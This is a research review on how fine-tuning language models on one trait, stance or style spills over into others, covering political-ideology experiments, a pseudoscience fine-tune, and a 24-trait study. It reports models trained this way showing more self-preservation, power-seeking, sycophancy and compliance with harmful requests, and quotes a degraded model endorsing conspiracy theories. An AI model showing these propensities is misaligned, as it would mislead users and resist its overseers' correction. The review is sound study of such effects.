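Chen, He and colleagues (2024) first reported the effect in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* They used GPT-4 to generate about 6,000 questions on crime, the economy, gender, immigration, race and science, with a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 on 1,000 answers with the same leaning on a single topic, after removing questions that touched on any of the other five. GPT-4 labelled the fine-tuned models' answers as left (−1), neutral (0) or right (1).

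After training on left- or right-leaning answers about one topic, GPT-3.5 and Llama both moved in that direction on most of the others. GPT-3.5, for example, leaned strongly right on science after training on right-leaning answers about race. Small amounts of training data often had this effect too. A hundred left-leaning answers about gender moved Llama to the left on the economy, immigration and race, although a hundred right-leaning ones barely changed its answers on immigration. The effect was still substantial when only about one training example in fifty was political.

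The test probably exaggerated the change, because the prompt required an answer reflecting "a distinct political ideology". A model that has to pick a side may well pick the one it was just trained on, even if it would answer an ordinary question much as it did before training. The researchers also gave the models the Political Compass test, a questionnaire with an economic and a social scale, and the results moved in the expected directions.

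*Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used the same questions to look for the cause inside four small open models. For each topic, the researchers trained a left-leaning and a right-leaning version of a model and measured how much the activity of each neuron (a single unit in one of its layers) differed between the two. About 4 per cent of neurons, which they called general political neurons, differed strongly on all six topics. Under 1 per cent were specific to particular topics.

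Copying the activity of the general neurons from a right-leaning model into the original model moved the original's answers right on every topic. Copying the activity of the topic-specific neurons mainly affected the topic in question. Freezing the general neurons, so that fine-tuning couldn't alter them, reduced the spread to other topics, while freezing random neurons did not.

Zhang and colleagues report a reduction of about 20 per cent. For Llama-3.1-8B, this seems to be the absolute fall in their measure of the spread. The average fell from 0.63 to 0.42, a reduction of a third. The reduction ranged from about half after training on crime to 8 per cent after training on science. So these neurons carry some of the ideology from one topic to another, but most of the spread occurs without any change to them.

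### Two hundred answers about economics

GPT-4 had written those training answers to convey a political side. Graham and colleagues tested whether subtler material would have the same effect. They wrote 200 technical questions about economics, such as what determines the best tax base, and had Claude Opus 4 answer each from a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced point of view. The right-leaning answer about tax recommends taxing consumption, because taxes on capital discourage investment, while the left-leaning one recommends progressive taxes on capital income and wealth. Both are in dry academic prose, and the researchers forbade any mention of parties, politicians or culture-war subjects. All the data passed OpenAI's moderation check.

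They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 separately on each set and asked it about subjects far from economics. An LLM judge scored each answer from 0 (right-leaning) to 1 (left-leaning), and for each question they calculated:

shift = average score after fine-tuning − average score before

The shift for a category is the average of the shifts on all its questions. On criminal justice, for instance, the original model averaged 0.65 and the model trained on right-leaning economics averaged about 0.33, a shift of −0.32. Their term "breadth" means the range of categories in which the average shift clearly differs from zero.

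| Subject of the questions | Right-leaning economics | Left-leaning economics | Balanced economics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | −0.32 | +0.20 | −0.11 |
| Environment | −0.25 | +0.17 | −0.10 |
| Education | −0.21 | +0.19 | −0.06 |
| Health and medicine | −0.17 | +0.23 | −0.05 |
| Cultural taste | −0.13 | +0.20 | −0.02 |
| Consumer preferences | −0.18 | +0.16 | −0.01 |
| Food and drink | −0.11 | +0.14 | −0.01 |
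| Hobbies and practical skills (control) | −0.02 | +0.05 | 0.00 |

The average shift across ten political and cultural categories was about 0.20 in either direction. The shifts on new economics questions were −0.26 and +0.24, so spillover to the other categories was around 80 per cent. In Coppock and Green's experiments on people, spillover was close to zero. Four passes through 200 answers is much more exposure than reading one opinion piece, but the gap is very large.

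Training on the balanced answers also moved the model slightly to the right, by 0.05 on average. Graham and colleagues think that even balanced economics has right-wing associations for GPT-4.1. The original model averaged about 0.58, a little to the left of neutral, so a simpler possible explanation is that training it to balance every economic argument made it more neutral about everything else.

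The results were nearly the same when three other models acted as judge. The pattern also appeared in a test that needed no judge, in which the models had to choose between a left-wing and a right-wing answer. The original model chose the left-wing answer 70 per cent of the time. That fell to 42 per cent after training on right-leaning economics and rose to 86 per cent after training on left-leaning economics, while the balanced model chose it 59 per cent of the time. These figures average over both orders of the answers, which matters because the right-leaning model changed its majority choice on 40 per cent of the questions when the researchers swapped the order.

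Mixing in an equal number of ordinary examples cut the left-leaning model's shift by about half. It weakened the right-leaning model's shift more, leaving a clear shift on only two of the ten subjects, probably because that model's training had to work against GPT-4.1's original lean.

The effect was much weaker in Gemma 3, an open model from Google. Training on right-leaning economics answers shifted it by −0.04, no more than balanced ones did (−0.06), while left-leaning ones shifted it by +0.09. The forced choices showed a clearer difference between right-leaning and balanced training. Gemma picked the left-wing answer 39 per cent of the time before training, 32 per cent after the balanced answers and 21 per cent after the right-leaning ones.

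### How much a few examples in the prompt can do

A model might already associate low taxes with tough sentencing, in which case fine-tuning would only bring out what was there. To check, Graham and colleagues used few-shot prompting, which means putting examples in the prompt instead of training on them. They gave the original GPT-4.1 five question-and-answer pairs from a training set and told it to keep the same perspective and values on all topics. They call the difference between the two methods amplification:

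amplification = shift from fine-tuning − shift from the examples in the prompt

They conclude that prompting shifts the model in the same direction as fine-tuning, but less far. Their figures support this more clearly for the right than for the left. Left-leaning examples in the prompt shifted the model by an average of +0.15 over the ten categories, about three-quarters of the effect of fine-tuning. Right-leaning examples had almost no average effect (−0.01), and on criminal justice they moved the model to the left.

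This may be because a prompt like this makes the model more willing to give opinions, and GPT-4.1's own opinions lean left. That would add to the effect of the left-leaning examples and cancel much of the effect of the right-leaning ones. Comparing the two sides removes any shift they share. The two prompted models were 0.16 apart on average, and the two fine-tuned models 0.40 apart, so prompting reproduced about 40 per cent of the difference. On new economics questions, it reproduced about three-quarters. A substantial part of the ideology was therefore available to the model before fine-tuning, which added to it, especially on subjects other than economics.

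Models with similar averages can also differ on individual preferences. Another group trained GPT-4.1 to say that it was conscious, and it began to express preferences that were not in the training data. Graham and colleagues put ten of those training examples in a prompt instead. Across twenty preferences and attitudes, the prompted model expressed each one 27 per cent of the time on average, and the fine-tuned model 32 per cent. But the prompted model expressed a desire for more power in 87 per cent of answers, compared with 51 per cent for the fine-tuned model. It expressed the view that it is good for AI to improve itself in only 50 per cent, compared with 94 per cent for the fine-tuned model. Putting examples of insecure code in a prompt did not make the model broadly misaligned.

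### Country music, sports teams and old bird names

Even training on musical taste can shift a model's political answers. Graham and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 100 short answers that favoured country music, and another copy on answers that favoured hip-hop, pop and indie. The country model moved further right than the economics model on education (−0.32) and the environment (−0.31). On the Political Compass, it moved from the left-libertarian corner to the right-authoritarian one. On a German voting-advice questionnaire, the original GPT-4.1's answers were closest to the Greens' positions, and the country model's were closest to those of the AfD, the party furthest to the right.

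Some of the answers expressed moral judgements as well as musical taste. For example, when asked what to play for children, the country version recommended songs with "lyrics that aren't filthy". But nobody could deduce a position on environmental regulation from that, so the model must have relied on an association.

Results from other training sets suggest that a model takes on a type of person, along with the opinions that person would have. A model trained to speak like a snob about classical music moved right on personal relationships (−0.19) but slightly left on the environment (+0.08), a mixture closer to an old-fashioned professor's views than to a political party's. Training GPT-4.1 on fifty pieces of workplace advice in the voice of a diversity-focused consultant moved it left almost as far as training it on left-leaning economics did.

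Training on sports team preferences had a much less orderly effect. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained two copies of Qwen2.5-32B on just under 100 examples each, all asking for the model's favourite team. One copy always named a team from the American South, and the other always named one from a coastal state. Terry registered nine political questions in advance, with answers from 0 to 9, and predicted that the southern model would become more conservative and the coastal model more liberal.

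Neither did. Both models changed considerably, but in much the same way and with no consistent political direction. For example, both rated their support for gun rights and for abortion higher than the original did. The original rated its support for gay marriage at 9 almost every time, while the new models occasionally answered 1. When Terry asked them to explain such ratings, they sometimes defended them, sometimes said they had meant the opposite, and sometimes wrote nonsense, as when the coastal model justified a 9 for abortion with "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection".

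Terry suggests that the models may simply have learned to express opinions, which the original model avoids, or may have become less coherent. Some loss of consistency is normal after fine-tuning. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmless code made models' repeated answers 60 per cent less stable on average, though most of the answers that varied did so by only one point. Some answers in Terry's experiment moved much further. Whatever the cause, the experiment shows that a model can change many of its political answers without acquiring an ideology. A study that trained only the southern model and looked only at gun rights would have seemed to confirm the prediction. The economics results are more convincing because the left-leaning and right-leaning models moved in opposite directions.

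Some equally harmless cues do have a consistent effect. Terry describes work from 2025 in which Betley and colleagues trained a model to use nineteenth-century names for birds. The model then generally behaved as if it belonged to the nineteenth century. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) describes a model that learned only to match numbers with places, such as 91 with Danzig, the German name for the Polish city of Gdańsk. Nothing in the training data was nationalist, but the model began to bring up German nationalism and Germany's imperial and Nazi past. Perhaps these cues work because few people today would use such names, whereas people of every political opinion support the same sports teams.

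### Extreme in both directions

Graham and colleagues also trained three copies of GPT-4.1 on 100 questions about food safety. One learned scientific answers, and another learned accurate answers that sounded like a wellness magazine. The third learned the pseudoscientific claims that raw milk protects itself from bacteria, that the senses are more reliable than a thermometer, and that the range of dangerous temperatures is "more flexible than we're told".

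They tested all their models on 85 prompts designed to draw out extreme right-wing views, such as race science and antisemitism, and 85 for extreme left-wing views, such as support for revolutionary violence. Another 40 prompts came from imaginary users with dangerous delusions, including one who had stopped taking insulin because of "blocked chakras". An LLM judge scored extremity from 0 (none) to 1, and pushback from 0 (the model endorses the delusion) to 1 (the model firmly corrects it).

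| Training data | Extremity, right-wing prompts | Extremity, left-wing prompts | Pushback on delusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original GPT-4.1) | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.74 |
| Right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Balanced economics | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| Left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| Country music | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Scientific food safety | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.82 |
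| Accurate food safety, wellness tone | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| Food pseudoscience | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

The pseudoscience model was about equally extreme on the left and the right. We would expect this from a model that had become anti-establishment, since in people this orientation is nearly independent of left and right. But a model that had become less capable, or one that agreed with whatever the user seemed to want, could produce the same scores.

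Mid-range extremity scores are hard to interpret on their own, because the judge is instructed to give 0.4 to 0.6 to a vague answer or an unexplained refusal, and 0.2 to 0.4 to a refusal with a brief explanation. The economics models rose on both scales, but so did the balanced model, whose training favored no ideology, so the increases may mostly reflect shorter refusals. In a later run with five answers to each right-wing prompt, however, the right-leaning model scored higher (0.40) than the balanced one (0.29) and the original (0.14).

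The pseudoscience model's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 94.6 to 78.4 per cent, while every other model stayed within a point of the original. A model that was only confused might have similar extremity scores, at around 0.5, but its pushback score would be between 0.3 and 0.5, the range for muddled or evasive answers to a delusion. The pseudoscience model scored 0.10, which means that it typically endorsed the delusion. General degradation may have contributed to the result, but it can't account for these endorsements.

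It is harder to rule out that the models were agreeing with the user. Many of the prompts were leading questions, and a model that accepts every premise will look far right on one set and far left on the other. Ordinary models already do this to some extent. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) reports that political assumptions built into a question move models' answers towards those assumptions. Trained flattery also spreads very easily. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained five open models to flatter users who asked about law or medicine. They found that the models flattered users about as often on other subjects, whereas unsafe advice spread less readily.

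However, the food training gave the model little opportunity to learn agreement, because its questions were neutral and technical and contained no user opinion to endorse. Less pushback also doesn't always come with more extreme answers. The model with the wellness tone pushed back less than the original, but its score on right-wing prompts barely rose. And in one published exchange, the pseudoscience model contradicted the user to defend a conspiracy theory, where a flatterer would have agreed with the user. When the user said that the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, a forged account of a Jewish plot to rule the world, was fake, the model replied that the eagerness to call it "debunked" was itself suspicious.

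Distrust of elites doesn't explain all of the model's answers either. The model assured one user that a guaranteed 400 per cent return on a cryptocurrency was not a fraud, and suggested to another that only a few dozen people might have died in the Tiananmen Square massacre. Somebody who suspected powerful people of hiding their crimes would be unlikely to say either. In both answers, the model sided with claims most experts reject, regardless of who benefits. Graham and colleagues similarly describe the model as endorsing claims presented as challenges to the mainstream, whether from the left or the right.

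That resembles one part of conspiracism, the suspicion of official accounts, which the model learned fairly directly from training data claiming that scientists and modern food systems had misled readers. The result is weaker evidence that the model also picked up the rest of the human cluster. The researchers didn't measure populism or antisocial traits, and the right-wing prompts mix conspiracy theories with plain bigotry. The wellness style also spread to questions about hobbies and games, where there is no establishment to distrust. The shift towards credulous answers was 0.59 on those questions and 0.88 on health questions.

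Independence from left-right politics is also uncertain. Gemma's average political score hardly moved after the same pseudoscience training (+0.01), but in the forced choices it picked the left-wing answer 27 per cent of the time, down from 39. A better test would have users defend the official account of an event, which an agreeable model would accept and a suspicious one would dispute. Giving the same model a conspiracism scale with some of the statements reversed would also show whether it was merely agreeing.

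## Do human trait correlations predict which model traits move together?

The correlation between two traits in people only weakly predicts whether training a language model towards one will change the other. The effect of the same training on a different model is a much better predictor. In the most direct test, *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) raised 24 traits one at a time and measured the effect on the other 23. None of the 24 is conspiracism, so the study tests the comparison between models and people in general, but not for conspiracy beliefs.

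### Twenty-four traits, raised one at a time

Some of the traits come from personality psychology, such as narcissism, agreeableness, neuroticism and honesty-humility (being sincere, fair and modest). Others are concerns of AI safety researchers, such as power-seeking, self-preservation and compliance with harmful requests. The rest are mostly moral outlooks and habits of reasoning.

The researchers used four methods to raise each trait. They told the model in a system prompt to show the trait, put eight example answers in the prompt, fine-tuned the model on 50 example answers, or used reinforcement learning to reward answers that scored highly. An LLM judge then rated the model's answers to at least 100 test questions per trait on a scale from 0 to 100.

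The researchers worked with Qwen3.5-9B, its base version (before training as an assistant), and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. They did not use every method on every model, which left ten combinations of model and method and 240 runs. They excluded 24 runs in which the target trait hardly moved.

An example answer written to show one trait can easily show another. To limit this, the researchers scored every example on all the other traits and replaced questions that brought out unintended traits. They accept that some overlap remains.

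### One cell of the matrix

For each method and model, the results form a matrix. The rows are the traits the researchers raised and the columns are the traits they measured. Each cell holds the spillover from a trait A to a trait B:

spillover = (average logit of B after raising A − average logit of B before) / σ

The logit of a judge's score is ln((score + 0.5) / (100.5 − score)), which stretches the two ends of the scale. The divisor σ is the standard deviation of B's logits across questions for the original model and all versions altered by the same method.

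A simplified example for the honesty-humility and narcissism cell uses only one test question. The judge scores the model's answer 20 for narcissism before training in honesty-humility and 10 afterward. The logits are ln(20.5 / 80.5) = −1.368 and ln(10.5 / 90.5) = −2.154, a change of −0.786. If σ is 1.33, the spillover is −0.786 / 1.33 = −0.59. These scores are invented, but −0.59 is the average spillover Hunter and colleagues found for this pair after fine-tuning. On this scale, a fall from 20 to 10 is about as large as a fall from 50 to 31.

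In a typical run, the other traits changed by about a quarter as much as the target trait (a median ratio of 0.27). The ratio stayed between 0.20 and 0.31 for every method, for each type of model, and for both raising and lowering a trait.

This ratio is not quite comparable with the 18 per cent spillover among conspiracy beliefs in the 2024 chatbot experiment. Hunter and colleagues averaged the sizes of the changes regardless of sign, so random fluctuations count as spillover instead of cancelling out. The ratio is also far below the figure of about 80 per cent that Graham and colleagues found after training on economics. That is unsurprising, since Graham and colleagues measured other political and cultural opinions, whereas most pairs among these 24 traits have no obvious connection.

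### How well do the human correlations do?

To make a forecast based on human psychology, the researchers listed published evidence for 27 pairs of traits, such as a correlation of about −0.40 between honesty-humility and narcissism. They gave the list to a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, which had no access to the results. Claude scored each trait on six broad dimensions, including empathy and rule-following, and predicted that traits with similar scores would move together. This produced predictions for all 276 pairs of the 24 traits, although the list covered fewer than a tenth of them.

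Some of the listed evidence also fits only loosely. For example, the human counterpart to claims of superintelligence is that narcissists tend to overrate their own IQ.

The researchers compared forecasts with results using rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the cells in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. For fine-tuning, the forecast based on human correlations scored 0.32. The table compares this score with those of the other forecasts they tried.

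| Basis of the forecast | Rank correlation with spillover from fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning other models on the same trait | 0.71 |
| A system prompt for the same trait | 0.58 |
| Average effect of fine-tuning on other traits | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning on the same trait | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, given no theory | about 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on neutral answers | 0.34 |
| Human trait correlations | 0.32 |
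| The model's forecast of its own changes | 0.24 |
| The effect in the reverse direction | 0.18 |

The human correlations account for about 15 per cent of the variance common to the models, if that common part is about 0.69 of the total. Squaring 0.32 gives 0.10, and 0.10 / 0.69 is about 0.15. Hunter and colleagues instead describe 0.32 as roughly half the predictable signal, because results from different models agreed with one another at only about 0.69.

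For the pairs with the strongest correlations in people, the figure was 0.41. We would expect a higher figure if models had inherited human structure, but the 0.41 is based on 58 cells. Even if those cells were independent, the 95 per cent interval would run from about 0.17 to 0.60, so the difference from 0.32 could easily be due to chance.

Claude predicted about as well with no theory as with the list of human evidence, so the published correlations added nothing measurable to an informed guess. The human pattern may still be relevant, because Claude may have relied on human psychology both times, given how much its training data includes about personality.

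The test may also be circular, because Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is related to the model that made the predictions, wrote most of the example answers. If both models associate narcissism with boasting about intelligence, Sonnet could have put that association into the training data and the other model could have predicted it. In an earlier experiment, Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary answers written by three other models, and it took on the general tendencies of two of them. The correlations between how each of those two models differed from Llama and how Llama changed were 0.90 and 0.71.

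The average is 0.32, but the values vary widely between traits. The human correlations predicted spillover fairly well for narcissism, power-seeking, compliance with harmful requests and claims of superintelligence (0.49 to 0.71). They barely predicted it for self-preservation (−0.14), weighing up expected outcomes (0.12), taste (0.17) and adherence to procedure (0.18). They also missed some large effects. For example, training the models to sound certain lowered their agreeableness by 2.2, when the forecast was about zero.

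### Drift

Much of the spillover had little to do with the trait the researchers targeted. They call this shared movement "drift" and measure it as a trait's average change across all runs that targeted something else. In Qwen3.5-9B, fine-tuning on almost anything made the model care less about the user (−0.99), claim more often to be sentient (0.72) and comply with more harmful requests (0.56). A forecast from drift alone scored 0.58, as good as one from a system prompt for the trait in question.

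The researchers also fine-tuned each model on answers that expressed no particular trait, to check that the result was not due to their choice of traits. After this neutral training, Qwen moved in the same direction on all three measures, but less far (−0.34, 0.15 and 0.15). Across all traits and models, the effects of neutral training correlated with drift at 0.46. In Qwen, neutral training shifted traits about half as much as a typical spillover, so a substantial part of the quarter reported above might have followed any fine-tuning.

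Qwen's traits tended to drift back towards those of its base model. Across the 24 traits, drift correlated at 0.88 with the difference between the base model and the finished assistant, perhaps because further training undoes some of the training that made the model an assistant.

The researchers found something similar inside an earlier model, Qwen3-8B-Base. They recorded how fine-tuning on each of 24 traits shifted the model's activations on neutral prompts. The cosine between shifts was positive for all 276 pairs of traits, even those that are opposites in behaviour. A common direction made up about half the length of each shift. Once the researchers removed it, the shifts for opposite traits were no more opposed than those for random pairs.

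Drift makes the comparison with people harder to interpret. A correlation between two human traits is specific to that pair, whereas drift moves a trait in the same way whichever other trait the researchers target. Drift therefore adds noise to the test of the human correlations, and 0.32 may understate how well they predict the rest of the spillover. The 0.71 from other models probably overstates how well those models predict it. They trained on the same example answers, and if they also drifted in similar ways, they would agree even on changes unrelated to the target trait.

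### Cooperative, but not kind

In people, cooperativeness correlates with kindness, so training a model to cooperate was forecast to make it more agreeable and less willing to do harm. Instead, averaged over the three models, fine-tuning lowered agreeableness and care for the user by 0.52 each, and raised punitiveness by 0.62 and compliance with requests to harm, sabotage or retaliate against somebody by 0.84. For the cells in the cooperation row, the human forecast had a correlation of −0.44 with the results.

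Drift may explain much of this. In Qwen, training on other traits also made the model less caring and more compliant, by amounts of the same order. The rise in compliance is larger than Qwen's drift, though, plausibly because the models learned cooperation partly as doing what someone asks. A cooperative person can refuse to help with a cruel plan, but 50 examples of cooperation may not teach a model when to refuse.

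Other harmless-looking traits also had unwelcome effects in all three models. A taste for risk increased compliance with harmful requests (0.65), and rule-based ethics increased self-preservation (0.57). Training models to claim that they were sentient had the largest effect, increasing self-preservation by 1.10. Human trait correlations can't predict this last effect, because nobody has measured how people who claim to be sentient differ from people who don't.

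### Effects that run one way

A correlation is symmetric by definition. If honesty-humility correlates at −0.40 with narcissism, narcissism correlates at −0.40 with honesty-humility. Spillover has no such constraint, and after fine-tuning it was barely symmetric at all. Honesty-humility training lowered narcissism by 0.59, almost exactly as predicted, but narcissism training lowered honesty-humility by only 0.08. (The first figure leaves out Qwen3.5-9B, where training failed to raise honesty-humility.)

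The results for spitefulness were similar. Training a model to be spiteful increased compliance with harmful requests by 1.2, punitiveness by 0.65 and power-seeking by 0.43. But training a model to be narcissistic or to seek power or resources changed spitefulness by no more than 0.17 in either direction, although the forecast was a rise of 0.3 to 0.6.

Across all the pairs the researchers could compare, trait A's effect on trait B only weakly predicted B's effect on A (0.18). The effects were much more symmetric under reinforcement learning (0.56), so the asymmetry isn't simply a property of the models. Drift must contribute to the asymmetry, because drift depends on which trait the researchers measure, not which one they train.

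Asymmetry limits how well any set of correlations could predict the effects, but it can't be the main reason the human correlations did so poorly. The best symmetric forecast for a pair is the average of its two effects. If those effects correlate at 0.18, their average would still correlate with each at √((1 + 0.18) / 2) = 0.77, far above 0.32.

A one-way effect also does not prove that models differ from people. Making someone more modest might reduce their narcissism even if making them more narcissistic did not change their honesty, and a survey taken at one time could not detect this asymmetry. Some of the mismatch may therefore come from comparing static constraint (which traits occur together) with dynamic constraint (how changing one trait affects others).

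### Three clusters

Hunter and colleagues also treated each altered version of a model as a person taking a personality test. Using all four methods gave them 73 to 89 versions per model. They subtracted each method's average effect to remove drift, then ran a factor analysis on the 19 traits closest to human personality. Three factors accounted for about half the variance.

| Cluster | Traits and their loadings |
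|---|---|
| Grandiosity | Narcissism 0.86, claims of superintelligence 0.85, taste for risk 0.83, power-seeking 0.81, sycophancy 0.73, claims of sentience 0.54, pursuit of resources 0.51 |
| Care | Agreeableness 0.88, care for the user 0.83, punitiveness −0.68, care for animals 0.59, virtue ethics 0.50, spitefulness −0.44, neuroticism −0.43 |
| Honesty and rules | Honesty-humility 0.92, cooperation 0.78, rule-based ethics 0.75 |

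Self-preservation and utilitarian ethics belonged to none of the factors. The factors were nearly the same in all three models, with a similarity of at least 0.92. By convention, 0.85 or more counts as the same factor, and shuffled data rarely exceeded 0.58. This agreement is impressive, but two of the three models are versions of one Qwen model, and all three received the same examples.

As in people, narcissism in the models goes with power-seeking, and agreeableness is opposed to spite. But narcissistic people also tend to be spiteful, whereas in the models these traits fall mainly on different factors, and the narcissistic versions were more likely to flatter the user. Honesty-humility clusters with cooperation instead of sitting at the opposite end from narcissism. The traits may be less separate than the table suggests, because the method requires uncorrelated factors and the table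 gives only each trait's largest loading.

The number of factors depends on which runs the analysis includes. The data supported one or two factors when the analysis included only the 14 to 18 runs per model that used fine-tuning to raise a trait. The number also depends on which traits the researchers chose to raise, much as the groups on a map of conspiracy theories depend on which theories a survey includes.

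The study's list of traits also omits populism and distrust of institutions. The nearest traits are narcissism, which correlates weakly with conspiracism in people, and perhaps punitiveness. Of the five broad personality traits, the list includes only agreeableness and neuroticism. Fine-tuning did not raise neuroticism in any of the models, and it raised agreeableness only in the base model. So the study hardly tests whether the best-documented human correlations carry over to fine-tuning.

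The researchers ran each condition only once, so any single result could be off by an unknown amount. The overall pattern is more reliable because fine-tuning different models gave similar results. A second judge's scores for 1,200 answers also correlated at 0.92 with the first judge's, but human raters made only spot checks.

### A circle of values

*Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian et al., 2026) makes a related comparison using values instead of personality traits. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranged human values in a circle, with compatible ones such as benevolence and universalism close together and conflicting ones such as self-direction and conformity far apart. In a version with 20 values, each step round the circle is 18 degrees, and the expected similarity of two values is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 0.95 for neighbours, 0 for values five steps apart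 and −1 for opposites.

The researchers computed a steering vector for each value and tested whether values closer together on the circle had more similar vectors. In the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, vectors made the way persona vectors are, by subtracting average activations, had a rank correlation of 0.46 with the circle. The best method, which used a sparse autoencoder, reached 0.51. In the finished assistant, these correlations fell to 0.24 and 0.33. Methods that directly optimize a vector to make the model choose the desired answer steered the target value about as well, but their vectors barely correlated with the circle (−0.06 to 0.12).

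Similar vectors can have different effects, as Feng and colleagues found with nervousness and carelessness. Abootorabi and colleagues therefore also steered the model towards each value and recorded how often it then chose answers expressing each of the other 19. To remove drift, they subtracted the average for each row and column of the resulting matrix. Hunter and colleagues did not make this correction in their human comparison. Methods whose vectors resembled the circle tended to strengthen compatible values and weaken opposing ones, while the other methods showed little sign of this pattern.

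Some of the match may come from the examples, because one argument can express several values. If neighbouring values appear in the same arguments, their vectors will be similar for that reason. When the researchers favoured examples labelled with a single value, the correlations fell but remained statistically significant. The circle is also a theory about people rather than a set of correlations measured in them.

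Still, in both studies, changing the same trait or value did not always have the same side effects. Steering vectors that are equally good at changing one value can differ in how they affect the others, and the effects on other traits of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the same trait correlated at only 0.42. Blas and colleagues found their partial match with human metatraits using a single steering method, and another method might have given a different result.

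### Are the links tighter than in people?

Correlations between traits usually look stronger when models answer questionnaires than when people do. In *Persona Jailbreaking in Large Language Models*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that correlations among the five broad personality traits average 0.74 in absolute value in models, against 0.31 in people. Openness and extraversion correlate at 0.94 in models and 0.43 in people. Conscientiousness and agreeableness are the only pair less correlated in models than in people, and the difference is slight.

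Models also exaggerate the correlations between traits when they play particular people. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *From Five Dimensions to Many*, gave several models the answers of 816 Chinese adults to a 20-question personality test and had them predict the same people's answers to nine other questionnaires. The correlations in the predictions had the same pattern as the real ones but were stronger. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the slope of predicted correlations against real ones was 1.42, so a human correlation of 0.30 became about 0.43.

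Liu and colleagues attribute this gap to cleaner data, which explains only part of it. People answer carelessly or misread questions more often than a model does, which weakens their correlations. The model-generated answers were more consistent, with an average reliability of 0.87 against 0.75 for people. Random error multiplies the correlation between two scales by the square root of the product of their reliabilities, so this improvement should raise correlations by a factor of only about 0.87 / 0.75 = 1.16. Correlations among the more attentive participants were only 1.08 times those in the full sample. A more likely explanation for the rest of the gap is that the model derived every prediction from the same 20 answers and so left out whatever else makes people differ. Other simulated respondents also leave out such differences.

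Correlations across many models have a different problem. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave a 300-question personality test to 56 models. Such tests include opposite statements, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". People who agree with one tend to disagree with the other. For neuroticism, the correlation between the two sets of answers was −0.82 in nearly 21,000 people, but +0.68 across the models. Models that agreed more with one set of statements also agreed more with the opposite set, so they differed mainly in how readily they chose high numbers on the answer scale.

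Meyer and colleagues estimate that this habit accounts for 81 to 90 per cent of the variation between models, compared with 9 to 16 per cent between people. It was weaker in the most capable models but did not disappear. It would make unrelated traits correlate on a questionnaire with too few reversed statements, and most conspiracism scales have too few.

Even if a model's questionnaire answers show a human-like pattern, its behaviour may not. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared six base models with the versions trained to follow instructions. In the trained versions, self-control was more strongly related to the five broad traits, mostly in the directions found in people. The researchers then gave 12 trained models tasks that measured risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy. Only about 24 per cent of the links between a model's self-reported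 traits and its behaviour were statistically significant, and 52 per cent of those ran in the human direction, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance.

Training as an assistant strengthened the human pattern for Han and colleagues but weakened it for Abootorabi and colleagues. Their methods may help to explain the difference, since Han and colleagues analysed what models reported about themselves and Abootorabi and colleagues compared directions in models' activations. Training on examples may also produce a more human pattern than prompting does. *BIG5-CHAT* (2024) reports that fine-tuned models reproduced human trait correlations more accurately than prompted ones.

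Hunter and colleagues had a judge score written answers instead of using self-report scales. Their results don't suggest unusually tight links between traits. Where the forecast based on human trait correlations predicted a sizeable effect, the observed effect was typically 63 per cent as large. This is weak evidence, because Claude chose the scale of the predictions. But weak spillover between traits would be compatible with strong correlations on questionnaires, as it is in people.

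### Traits without human names

All these comparisons start from human categories, which may not be the ones that best describe a model. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a questionnaire built around traits of language models, such as boldness, deference and responsiveness. Scores on these traits correlated only modestly with scores on the five broad human traits. The largest correlation was 0.53, between boldness and extraversion, and none was significant after correction for the number of tests. With only 25 models, however, the study could have missed a fairly strong correlation.

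*Persona Cartography* (2026) extends the idea by proposing to map a model's possible personas as positions in a space of traits. The researchers started with the five broad human traits and trained adapters, which are small add-ons to the weights, to raise or lower each one in six open models. Each adapter changed its target trait more than the others, and the effects of several adapters roughly added up when combined. Even a control adapter trained to leave all five traits alone made a model much more likely to apologise for mistakes it had not made, which resembles the drift that Hunter and colleagues found.

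They then looked for traits without choosing them in advance. They generated 2,500 conversations with Llama 3.1 8B, had the model answer 72 either-or questions after each one, and ran a factor analysis on the answers. This produced four factors: tone, initiative, didacticism (a tendency to lecture) and epistemic caution (care about claiming to know things). All four are recognisable chatbot habits, but none is a standard human personality trait. The factors only partly reappeared in other models.

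The new traits were no easier to isolate than the human ones. An adapter trained to increase initiative and another trained to reduce it both made the model less cautious about what it claimed to know. Because opposite adapters had the same side effect, the training itself probably caused it.

This method could reveal a general suspicion of official accounts as a trait of language models only if the questionnaire included questions where the models could express it in their answers.

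## What holds the clusters together in a model?

Several things probably hold the clusters together. The best-supported explanation is that training a model on one trait makes it act more like a certain kind of character, so it also picks up that character's other traits. But training can also make a model more negative in general or weaken the restraint its developer trained into it, and some apparent clusters come from the questionnaire or the judge. The mixture seems to differ between experiments.

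Each explanation predicts a different pattern when researchers train a model towards a single trait.

| Explanation | Other traits that should change | Would neutral training do the same? |
|---|---|---|
| The model takes on a character | Those that go with the trained trait in human writing | No |
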